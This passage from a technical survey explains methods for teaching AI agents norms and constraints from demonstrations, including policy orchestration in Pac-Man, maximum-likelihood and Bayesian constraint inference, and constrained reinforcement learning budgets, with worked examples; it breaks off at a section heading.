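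Three of Noothigattu's co-authors had already used Thompson sampling to combine rewards with norms in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). During a teaching phase, the agent is told whether each of its choices was allowed. Afterwards, it receives only rewards as feedback. It picks the arm with the highest weighted sum of expected reward and expected permissibility, and the designer sets the weight.

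In the main test, the agent recommended films to 100 users under invented rules about which genres are unsuitable for which age groups. With all the weight on reward, it broke the rules about 27,700 times in 50,000 recommendations. With a quarter of the weight on reward and 100,000 teaching examples, it broke none, and its average regret of 0.222 was close to the 0.229 of an agent that had the rules from the start. A second test, on doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin, was harder because the agent could increase its reward only by breaking the rule. With the same weight on reward, it broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions.

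Surprisingly, agents in the film test learned the constraints better from randomly chosen examples than from examples chosen by Thompson sampling. After 50,000 examples, an agent that relied only on the learned constraints made an average of 322 errors with Thompson sampling and one with random selection. This is probably because Thompson sampling soon concentrates on choices it predicts the teacher will allow, so the agent gets too few examples of what is forbidden.

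### Choosing between whole policies

A film recommendation earns a rating and, in the bandit model, changes nothing else. A robot's move also determines where the robot will be next. An orchestrator that looked only at immediate reward might steer into a dead end, so Noothigattu and colleagues include the value of the next state. The value function of a policy, $V(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows that policy from then on. The reward they feed to the bandit is

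$$r=\lambda\big(r^{C}+\gamma V^{C}(s')\big)+(1-\lambda)\big(r^{R}+\gamma V^{R}(s')\big)$$

Here $r^C$ is the inferred constraint reward for the step, $r^R$ is the task reward, and $s'$ is the new state. $V^C$ and $V^R$ are the value functions of the constraint policy and the task policy. The designer chooses the trade-off weight $\lambda$. The orchestrator always plays the task policy when $\lambda = 0$ and always plays the constraint policy when $\lambda = 1$.

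During training, the orchestrator repeatedly reads the context, picks a policy by Thompson sampling, and carries out that policy's action. It then observes both rewards and the new state, computes $r$, and updates its estimate for the policy it picked. Noothigattu and colleagues mention an earlier system by Laroche and Feraud that also used a bandit to select among policies. That system, however, assigned one policy to a whole episode and ignored the state.

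Each bracket in the formula has the same form as the target in Q-learning, so it estimates how good the action is by the standard of one policy. The orchestrator should pick the task policy when $1-\lambda$ times the task value gained exceeds $\lambda$ times the constraint value lost. If driving through the queue gains 1 in task value and loses 3 in constraint value, the two sides are equal at $\lambda = 1/4$. The robot drives through when $\lambda$ is below that and follows the constraint policy when it is above.

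$V^R$ is calculated as if the task policy will stay in charge from the next state on, and $V^C$ as if the constraint policy will, but the orchestrator may switch between them at any step. Both estimates can therefore describe futures that will not happen. For example, the agent may follow the task policy right up to the queue because $V^R$ includes the benefit of the short cut on the other side, only for the constraint policy to take over at the last moment and make the agent back away.

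### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Two capsules in the corners make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them. Eating a dot earns 10 points, eating a scared ghost earns 200, and clearing the maze earns 500. Colliding with an ordinary ghost ends the game and subtracts 500 points, and every step subtracts 1.

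The researchers defined eating ghosts as wrong. The agent had to learn this from demonstrations, even though the game rewards eating ghosts.

The researchers generated the demonstrations with a trained policy instead of collecting them from people. They trained the policy on the game's rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, then recorded 100 demonstrations. To imitate human error, they replaced the policy's action with a random one 3% of the time.

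IRL received four features: dots eaten, ghosts eaten, whether Pac-Man had won, and whether he had lost. The weights it inferred have no natural scale, so the researchers scaled them so that the sum of their absolute values was similar to that of the game rewards (1,210). The last column below scales them so that the sum is exactly 1,210.

| Feature | Game reward | Inferred weight | Inferred weight, rescaled |
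|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.00284 | +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.05507 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −0.97059 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.23434 | −225 |

(Knoks and Slavkovik, who question on philosophical grounds whether the constraint policy counts as a moral one, misprint the weight for winning as +0.5507.)

The inferred weight for ghosts has the right sign and is large, but the proportions between the weights are less reliable. As a check, the researchers also ran IRL on 100 recordings of the task policy, where the true answer is the game's own reward. Rescaled in the same way, the inferred reward for winning is 122 instead of 500, and the penalty for losing is 837 instead of 500. They write that the inferred and true weights lead to almost equivalent policies, which is all that linear IRL aims for. However, the proportions matter for the orchestrator because it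 adds the inferred reward to the game reward.

Over 100 games, the task policy averaged 1675.86 points, with a best game of 2144. The constraint policy averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about three in all. Noothigattu and colleagues put the highest possible score at 2170 when ghosts are eaten and 1370 when they are not.

For each of a range of $\lambda$ values, they then trained an orchestrator for 100 games and tested it on another 100. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22.

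At moderate values above the threshold, the agent learned to play the task policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and return to the task policy when the effect wore off. This is sensible because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is scared. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* reports the same weights, scores and threshold.

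### Why the threshold falls near 0.2

A rough answer follows from the table. The calculation is the present author's own and does not appear in either paper. If we ignore the value terms, eating a ghost costs 930 in constraint reward and earns 200 in game reward. The two cancel when

$$930\,\lambda=200\,(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda=\frac{200}{1130}\approx 0.18$$

This also explains why the change is so sharp. Every ghost carries the same penalty and earns the same reward, so all of them stop being worth eating at about the same $\lambda$. With bus queues of different lengths, the robot's behaviour would change at a different $\lambda$ for each length, so the overall change would be more gradual.

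The observed threshold is a little higher, possibly because of the value terms, which can shift it in either direction. Suppose a scared ghost stands still next to Pac-Man and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If Pac-Man steps back first, he can still eat the ghost two steps later, which is worth 0.81 × 200 = 162. Eating it at once gains only 38 more in task value, so the balance falls to 38/968, or about 0.04. If the ghost is about to recover, stepping back loses the whole 200 and the balance returns to 0.18.

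If the ghost is two steps away, moving closer is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 in task value, while stepping away and coming back later is worth 146. Moving closer barely lowers the constraint value, because $V^C$ is calculated as if the constraint policy will take over and turn away in time. The combined reward therefore favours approaching at any $\lambda$ below 1. The bandit fits both approaching and eating the ghost with a single straight line in distance, so the approaching steps can inflate its estimate of the task policy and raise the threshold. For task and constraint value to balance at a $\lambda$ between 0.215 and 0.22, eating a ghost that lowers constraint value by 930 would have to be worth about 258 in task value.

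The scaling could also explain the difference. If the researchers had matched the Euclidean lengths of the two sets of weights (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of the sums of absolute values, the penalty for a ghost would be 713, and the immediate trade-off would balance at 0.219, inside the observed interval. They say they used absolute values, so this may be a coincidence.

Either way, the meaning of $\lambda$ depends on the scaling. If the inferred weights were not rescaled, the penalty for eating a ghost would be 0.97 and the balance point would be $\lambda = 0.995$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 does not give the norm a fifth of the influence, so a designer has to test the setting and count violations to learn its effect. Violations were easy to count in Pac-Man because the researchers knew which act was wrong, but the method is meant for norms that nobody has written down,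 and it is unclear what to count for those.

### An easy test

The experiment shows that the three components work together and that a bandit can learn a sensible time to switch. It is weak evidence that the method can discover a norm, because the researchers knew the single prohibition in advance and "ghosts eaten" was one of only four features. IRL had to estimate the sign and size of a weight, but it did not have to identify what the norm was about.

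The choice of context also made learning easier. It contained only two variables, a constant 1 and the distance to the nearest scared ghost, which determines whether Pac-Man can soon break the norm. Noothigattu and colleagues write that they kept the context small to bring out the switching behaviour. Someone would have to realise that queues matter before the delivery robot's orchestrator could learn to switch policies at one.

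The norms an agent can learn through IRL depend on the features it uses. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) calls the original norm "Vegan Pac-man" and also considers a "vegetarian" version, in which only eating the blue ghost is forbidden. A feature that counts all ghosts together cannot express this version. If the demonstrators ate every ghost except the blue one, IRL could fit only one weight to both kinds, and the agent would learn to eat all ghosts or none.

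That work writes its prohibitions as explicit logical rules, as does *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which uses a smaller maze with one ghost and 11 food pellets. The 2022 system's rules give Pac-Man a duty of benevolence and count eating a blue ghost as eating a person, so a supervisor program can check his moves for compliance during play. Noothigattu and colleagues needed a norm they could check for a first test, and such a norm will usually be easy to state, but learning it from 100 demonstrations seems roundabout when two sentences are enough to state it.

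The demonstrations were also unusually easy to learn from, because they all came from the same trained program and its errors were random moves, which average out over more recordings. Errors that most people share, such as speeding, would not average out. Noothigattu and colleagues say they would have preferred human demonstrations, and they list IRL that can handle noisy data as future work.

The test also left the orchestrator little room to improve the score. The constraint policy alone scored 1268.52, and an agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1370, about 101 points more. The argument for a separate task policy is strongest when demonstrators are poor at the task, but these demonstrators played well.

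The task policy may still lead the agent into a position where the constraint policy cannot prevent a violation. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* points out that two scared ghosts can corner Pac-Man so that he has to eat one of them. The switching agent follows the task policy until it eats a capsule, and that policy was trained in a game where being surrounded by scared ghosts is an advantage. The constraint policy may therefore take over too late to avoid eating one. The experiment did not test for such cases.

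### Blending instead of switching

An orchestrator can take only the actions that its policies prescribe. Suppose the robot's task policy gives driving through the queue a probability of 0.6 and going round it 0.4, while its constraint policy gives going round 0.4 and taking the long way 0.6. If each policy prescribes its most probable action, the orchestrator can choose only between driving through and taking the long way. It can't go round, even though that is the second most probable action under both policies. Averaging the two policies gives driving through 0.3, going round 0.4 and the long way 0.3, so a robot that takes the most probable action from this blend goes round.

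Noothigattu and colleagues suggest such mixing as future work, and some of the same researchers later replaced the bandit with a model of human decision making. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, blend action probabilities in text-based adventure games. Their agents first learn to score as many points as possible. Separate classifiers, trained on human annotations instead of demonstrations, estimate whether each available action involves, say, killing or deception, and the agent acts on

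$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{task}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{ethical}}(a)$$

The designer can change $\alpha$ at any time without retraining. With a fixed $\alpha$, though, sampling actions from this blend is equivalent to choosing one of the two policies at random at every step, with the same probabilities whether or not a violation is possible. The Pac-Man orchestrator, by contrast, learned to use its constraint policy only when a violation was possible.

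Results on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games with labels for unethical acts, show how much can be lost this way. Scores are relative to the points available, and violations are scaled so that a random player's equal 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Blended, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
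| Blended, $\alpha$ = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Penalised for harm during training | 27.65 | 105.70 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that blending produces more ethical behaviour than penalising the agent during training. Blending did lead to slightly fewer total violations, but the blended agent with $\alpha$ = 0.5 lost almost half its points, while the penalised agent lost about two points. The totals are somewhat unfair to blending, because each blended agent was steered against only one kind of violation and the table averages over these agents. The effect on the targeted kind could be large. At $\alpha$ = 1, killing fell from 162.21 to 50.41.

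Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers' preferences and applied them to the agents penalised during training. Killing, deception and intended harm rose nearly to the levels seen in agents trained only for points.

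## How can a prohibition be inferred from what people avoid?

The Pac-Man agent learned its norm as a penalty, which it could trade against points. Many norms don't allow such trade-offs. Most people who pass a private garden don't weigh the owner's privacy against the minute they would save by cutting through. A delivery robot that weighed the two would drive through the garden whenever it was late enough.

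Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints from demonstrations. The designer supplies the task reward, such as the negative of the distance walked, and the algorithm searches for states, actions or features that the demonstrators treat as off limits. If crossing a garden would shorten people's walk and nobody does it, the garden is probably forbidden.

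The designer also supplies a model of what agents could do if nothing were forbidden. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a general model of cars includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. The algorithm would infer both limits and treat them alike. That is fine for predicting the car, but a designer who wants to teach norms still has to work out whether the demonstrators avoided something because it was forbidden or because they couldn't do it.

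### What to forbid

The method uses the hard-constraint version of the maximum entropy formula. Let $C$ be a set of forbidden state–action pairs. People who respect $C$ follow trajectory $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 0 if the trajectory breaks $C$. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$. For a set $\mathcal D$ of $N$ independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

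$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal D}e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally likely before seeing the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the most probable constraint given the demonstrations is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

The rewards in the product are fixed, so a new prohibition can change the probability of the demonstrations only through the indicators and $Z(C)$. If it excludes a demonstrated trajectory, that trajectory's indicator becomes 0, and so does the whole product. Otherwise, only $Z(C)$ changes. Excluding a trajectory removes its term from $Z(C)$, and a smaller $Z(C)$ makes the demonstrations more probable.

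Let $p$ be the probability that a trajectory breaks the constraint $C$ under the model without constraints. If no demonstration breaks $C$, imposing it shrinks $Z$ to $(1-p)Z$ and raises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations by $-N\ln(1-p)$, which grows with $p$. The algorithm therefore picks the constraint with the highest $p$ among those that every demonstration satisfies.

### Ten people on the pavement

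Suppose three routes lead to a house. The route through a private garden has a reward of −2, the pavement −4, and a long detour −6. Ten people make the trip, and all take the pavement.

| Route | Reward | Probability, nothing forbidden | Garden forbidden | Garden and detour forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | −2 | 0.867 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavement | −4 | 0.117 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Detour | −6 | 0.016 | 0.119 | 0 |
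| Log-likelihood of the ten trips | | −21.4 | −1.3 | 0 |

Forbidding the garden raises the log-likelihood by about 20.2, which makes the ten trips about 570 million times more probable. This is strong evidence, because without a prohibition nearly nine in ten walkers would be expected to cut through.

Forbidding the detour as well adds about 1.3 to the log-likelihood, even though nothing is wrong with taking it. With the garden closed, each walker has about a one-in-eight chance of taking the detour under the model, and there is a 28% chance that none of ten would. The absence of detours is therefore not surprising, but the likelihood still rises because removing any unused route shrinks $Z$.

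For this reason, the algorithm tends to forbid unvisited places. Scobee and Sastry point out that if it may choose any set of state–action pairs to forbid, the best solution is always to forbid every pair that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. A robot following that list would be safe in one sense, but if workmen closed the pavement, it would have no permitted way to reach the house.

### The greedy algorithm and its threshold

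A designer could prevent this by restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, which requires prior knowledge, or by penalising large sets of constraints, which may require comparing exponentially many combinations. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop early.

Each candidate for prohibition is a single state, action or feature. The algorithm calculates the proportion of expected trajectories that include each candidate. It discards the candidates that appear in any demonstration and forbids the remaining one with the highest proportion. If actions have deterministic outcomes, it also forbids actions that lead to a state with no permitted way to continue. It then recalculates the proportions for the remaining trajectories and repeats the process.

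Picking the best constraint at each step may miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ steps, the chosen constraints remove at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ constraints would remove. This lower bound is 75% for two constraints and never drops below about 63%. The guarantee covers only how much probability is removed, not whether the constraints are real.

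The algorithm measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the demonstrated distribution of trajectories to the model's. It stops adding constraints when the next one would reduce this divergence by no more than a set threshold. A constraint that removes a proportion $p$ of the currently expected trajectories reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$.

Forbidding the garden reduces the divergence by 2.02, and forbidding the detour then reduces it by 0.127. With a threshold of 0.2, the algorithm forbids the garden and stops. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, it forbids the detour too. At 0.1, it forbids anything that no demonstrator did if the model predicts that more than about 9.5% of walkers would do it.

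Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but this also means it ignores how much evidence there is. The method would infer the same two prohibitions from one walker on the pavement as from ten, although a single walker would have an 88% chance of skipping the detour if it were allowed.

The result also depends on the scale of the reward. If the three rewards were −4, −8 and −12, the model would predict more consistent choices, with only 1.8% of walkers taking the detour once the garden was closed. The method would then not forbid the detour under either threshold. Scobee and Sastry assume that the designer's reward already has the right scale.

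### A grid world and sixteen volunteers

The first test used simulated agents on a 9 by 9 grid. They travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and their reward was the negative of the distance travelled. The true constraints included forbidden cells, forbidden actions and a forbidden feature. From 100 demonstrations, with the threshold at 0.1, the algorithm identified constraints of all three kinds, which agreed with the true ones.

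The algorithm also missed some prohibitions. For example, moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, but an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. The algorithm can find a prohibition only where the reward would give people a reason to break it.

False prohibitions were less common with more demonstrations and a higher threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data closely even when many of its constraints were false, so a good fit was not evidence that the constraints were correct.

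*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method to worlds where actions have uncertain outcomes, and tests it on 100 synthetic demonstrations. The first three constraints raised the likelihood drastically. The gains dropped off after the fourth, but the fifth was still a true constraint, so a designer who stopped at four would have missed it. The sixth was false, and it lay right on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered.

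Scobee and Sastry's second test used recordings of real people, unlike the ethics shaping and Pac-Man experiments. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide and learned the reward from earlier walks through the empty room. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle. It didn't mark every square of the obstacle, but the squares it marked made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but might have marked more empty squares too.

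This shows that the method can handle the irregular paths of real walkers, but it is limited evidence about norms because the volunteers were avoiding a physical object. The researchers could also record the same task before the obstacle was there, whereas designers will rarely have recordings of a street from before its norms existed.

### One trespasser

Suppose an eleventh person cuts through the garden. If the garden were forbidden, that trip would have probability 0, and so would the whole set of recordings. The algorithm therefore can't forbid the garden, even if a thousand other people kept to the pavement. If the garden consists of many small squares, the algorithm can still forbid the ones that person didn't step on, which leaves a permitted path across the garden.

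This method goes wrong if even one person breaks a norm, whereas ethics shaping goes wrong when most people do. Designers could remove the violations before running the algorithm, but they would already have to know the norm to recognise them. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) avoids this problem by replacing hard constraints with soft ones. It trains a neural network to assign a penalty to each state and action, and requires only that the average total penalty per trajectory stay below a limit. The trespasser then raises the average slightly without making the recordings impossible. However, the agent learns to allow some violations, such as forcing one person aside per ten deliveries, and some norms permit none.

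### How certain is each prohibition?

Maximum likelihood treats the garden and the detour alike once both are on the list of constraints, even though the evidence is overwhelming for one and thin for the other. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) preserves this difference by inferring a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best set.

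The three routes show what this adds. Suppose the designer believes beforehand that each route other than the pavement has a 10% chance of being forbidden. After ten trips on the pavement, the probability for the garden is almost 100%. For the detour, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.281}\approx 0.28$$

The 0.281 is the chance that ten people would all skip a permitted detour. If the designer had started with a 50% belief that the detour was prohibited, the result would be 78%. The starting belief greatly affects the result for the detour but barely changes it for the garden.

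These probabilities let a designer decide how much evidence a prohibition needs. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* is designed for this use, on the grounds that practitioners want to apply only constraints that reach a desired level of confidence. A robot that required 95% confidence would stay out of the garden but could still take the detour.

Papadimitriou and colleagues' method can also learn from partial trajectories, even isolated state–action pairs, and from demonstrators who don't always choose well. They report that it learns more accurate constraints and produces safer policies than earlier methods.

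However, these probabilities are reliable only if the model is accurate. If 100 people took the pavement and none took the detour, the calculation would put the probability that the detour is forbidden above 99.9%, because the model predicts that about 12 of them would take it if it were allowed. A simpler explanation is that people choose the shorter route more consistently than the model assumes, but fixing the reward scale rules this out.

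A different trip might settle the question, though more recordings of the same one won't. If someone starts from a place where the detour is the shortest route and takes it, that one trip rules out the prohibition. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) seeks such informative demonstrations by accounting for the remaining uncertainty about the constraints. It reports more accurate constraints from substantially fewer demonstrations.

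Designers can also ask people to judge demonstrations. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations that a user has ranked. For example, a user might rank trips on the pavement highest, trips that clip the edge of the lawn next, and trips through the flower beds lowest. The method can then learn from violations, including that some are worse than others. The user has to recognise a bad trip, which is usually easier than writing down the rule it broke.

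### Allowed places and unlabelled places

The greedy algorithm goes through a list of candidates, but no such list exists for a robot whose position varies continuously. Later methods train a neural network to classify each position as allowed or forbidden. The demonstrations provide examples of allowed positions but none of forbidden ones.

A common solution is to train a policy on the task reward alone and compare its reward with the demonstrators'. If the policy gets more, it has probably broken a rule that they followed. But a route through a forbidden garden also includes the permitted pavement on either side, so labeling the whole route as forbidden would be wrong.

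Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, leave the policy's positions unlabelled. Their network learns to estimate the probability that a position $s$ comes from the demonstrations. They assume that every allowed position has the same chance $f$ of carrying the demonstrators' label, which gives

$$P(\text{labelled}\mid s)=f\cdot P(\text{allowed}\mid s)$$

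Positions count as allowed when the right-hand probability exceeds 0.5, so the network's output needs to exceed only $0.5f$. If $f$ is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. A spot by the garden gate with an output of 0.3 then has a 75% chance of being allowed, while a plain classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would forbid it. A spot in the middle of the lawn with an output of 0.05 has a 12.5% chance of being allowed and stays forbidden.

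The method assumes that the demonstrators and the policy spend their time in similar places, apart from the forbidden ones. This assumption is convenient but often false, so the method would probably forbid loading bays, which ethics shaping also penalised.

Neural networks add another difficulty, which Peng and Billard call "constraint forgetting". Once the policy learns to avoid the garden, it produces no more examples from there, and the network may revert to classifying the garden as allowed. To prevent this, Peng and Billard store the most clearly forbidden positions from each round and reuse them in later rounds. In one test, with six demonstrations of a route round an obstacle, part of the learned boundary was still wrong. They attribute this to poor coverage, which they regard as a fundamental problem of learning constraints without prior knowledge rather than a flaw in their algorithm.

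A second version, in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), drops the assumption about equal chances. It treats positions from the high-reward trajectories as reliably forbidden if they are further than a set distance from every demonstrated position, then trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the demonstrated ones. If the distance is zero, nearly every unvisited position counts as forbidden, which is the trivial solution again. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the distance is tricky and describe it as the user's belief about how large the forbidden region is.

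In one of Peng and Billard's tests, the constraint resembles a norm of manners. A simulated robot arm can move at up to 0.58 m/s along each axis, but the user wants it to go slower along two of the three, with a limit of 0.19 m/s on one of them. The agent had to infer these limits from 30 demonstrations by a trained program. Peng and Billard measured accuracy by dividing the volume that was both truly forbidden and classified as forbidden by the volume that was either. Their method scored 0.87, compared with 0.77 for maximum entropy constraint learning, an earlier neural method. The policies it produced broke the limits on 3.47% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the earlier method.

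The results are less reassuring for an arm that had to avoid tall cylinders. With two ways of training the policy, the classifier found 94.2% and 99.9% of the truly forbidden positions, and the arm entered the forbidden region on fewer than 1% of steps. However, only 47.6% and 42.1% of the positions the classifier marked as forbidden really were. The low violation rate doesn't reveal this error, because an agent that avoids too many places also commits few violations. The test therefore needs to measure both the violation rate and the share of positions marked as forbidden that really are.

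### Evidence from better routes

A simple way to avoid falsely prohibiting the detour is to count an alternative as evidence of a prohibition only if it earns more reward than the demonstration. Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay built a method on this idea in 2018. Ten people took the pavement even though the garden is a better route, which suggests that the garden is prohibited. Their avoidance of the detour isn't evidence of a prohibition, because the detour is worse than the pavement and a sensible walker would skip it whether or not it was allowed.

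Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply the idea to robots without known equations of motion. They first train a network on the demonstrations to predict how each action changes the robot's state. Then they take a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, make 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the actions, and predict where each would lead. They add up each version's reward, including an estimate of the reward still available after it ends, and keep the versions that score higher than the original. All this happens inside the learned model, so no robot has to carry out the altered actions, which may be unsafe.

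Zhang and colleagues prove that a kept sequence must break the constraint at some step if the demonstrator's trajectory is the best one allowed and the predictions and estimates are exact. If the sequence never broke the constraint, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued as well as possible from there, and earned more reward, so the original trajectory would not have been the best one allowed.

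The proof doesn't identify which step is forbidden. The method trains its network to give the whole sequence a high average score for being forbidden, so it also raises the scores of harmless steps, such as those on the pavement at the start of a short cut through the garden. In tests on five simulated robots, at least 92% of the kept sequences broke the constraint, and between 75% and 100% of the states in them were forbidden. For a running robot that had to stay in front of a certain point, none of the kept sequences broke the constraint on the first step and 83% did on the last.

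The method also uses the demonstrations themselves, through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe an optimal choice under constraints. Away from a forbidden area, no small change should improve an optimal trajectory. If a small change would improve it and the demonstrator still doesn't make that change, a constraint must be preventing it. For example, if someone walks right along the garden fence when one step to the side would shorten the trip, their path shows where the boundary is.

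Zhang and colleagues found that neither half works well alone. A constraint learned from only the altered sequences rejected every transition (a single step from one state to the next) in a separate test set, on all five robots. When learned from only the optimality conditions, the constraint was too permissive on four of the five.

The table compares the full method with ICSDICE (Guorui Quan and colleagues, 2024), which also needs recordings of agents that may have broken the constraint. The last two columns give the share of test-set transitions that the true constraint and the learned constraint each allow.

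| Simulated robot | What is forbidden | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE | Violations, Zhang and colleagues | Truly allowed | Allowed by the learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Blocked ant | Turning certain joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper | Bending the foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah | Going back past a set point | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
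| Walker | Moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

Violations fell by 35% to 97%. On every robot, though, the learned constraint forbade more overall than the true one. In four simple mazes, where the researchers could compare the learned and true forbidden areas directly, the overlap score averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE.

"Without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots' policies on the same 200,000 transitions of imperfect behaviour that the earlier methods used, minus those the learned constraint rejected. They also assume that the designer knows the exact task reward. When they replaced it with a learned estimate, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5. Also fitting the estimate to the slopes of the true reward reduced violations to 51.1, but a designer who knew those slopes would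 have little need for an estimate.

The demonstrators in these tests were programs that pursued the stated reward. Prohibitions are harder to infer from people, who may have different goals or not know the best route. If a public footpath behind the houses is quicker than the pavement but none of the ten walkers has heard of it, the method will wrongly mark the footpath as forbidden. It will make the same mistake if they all avoid the footpath because it is muddy but the designer's reward counts only distance.

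## How is an inferred constraint built into a policy and later revised?

An inferred constraint only describes what people avoid, so a designer still has to build it into the delivery robot's policy. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in how strictly the robot will obey the constraint and how much work it takes to change it later.

### Penalties, forbidden actions and budgets

The simplest way to build a constraint into a policy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the designer then has to guess its size. In the couriers' table, the short cut through the queue saves two minutes and forces three people aside, while going round saves one minute. A penalty of 0.4 per person makes the robot go round. If roadworks then made the way round a minute slower, the robot would take the short cut despite the penalty.

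A designer can also impose a hard constraint by removing forbidden actions from the robot's options, but has to check where the permitted actions lead. If the robot may not touch anyone in the queue but may approach at full speed, it can reach a point where every remaining action leads to a collision.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a violation budget and the algorithm finds the penalty. Each action has a cost $c(s,a)$, such as the number of people it forces aside, as well as a reward. The agent solves

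$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted reward, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected discounted cost, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Most algorithms combine the two in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\nu)=J_r(\pi)-\nu\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \nu\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\nu$ acts as a penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm trains the policy on the reward $r-\nu c$, measures how far its cost is from the budget, and adjusts the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

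$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is one person per ten deliveries, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The step size is 0.1, $\nu$ starts at 0, and we ignore discounting. With no penalty, the robot drives through the queue and forces three people aside, which is 2.9 over budget, so $\nu$ rises to 0.29. The short cut is now worth 2 − 0.87 = 1.13, still more than the 1 for going round. The robot drives through again, and the second update raises $\nu$ to 0.58. The short cut is then worth only 0.26, so the robot goes round.

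The robot is now under budget, so each further update lowers $\nu$ by 0.01. After 25 updates $\nu$ is 0.33, just below the 1/3 at which the two routes are equally good, and the robot drives through again. From then on it drives through in one of every 30 rounds of training, which averages 0.1 people per delivery, exactly the budget. The best policy within the budget has the same average, but drives through at random with probability 1/30. A designer who kept only the policy from the last round would get a robot that either always goes around or always drives through.

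If the roadworks made the short cut more rewarding, the multiplier, unlike a fixed penalty, would rise until the robot was back within the budget.

Liu and colleagues define a hard constraint as one whose budget equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero. With a budget of zero, $\nu$ rises with every violation and never falls.

Because the budget limits only the average cost, it may permit outcomes the designer didn't intend. *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) contrasts this kind of constraint with a probabilistic one, which limits how often the total cost may exceed a threshold. For example, a designer might require that no more than 1% of deliveries force more than one person aside. The policy above stays within its average budget but violates this limit, because it forces three people aside on 3.3% of deliveries.

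### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

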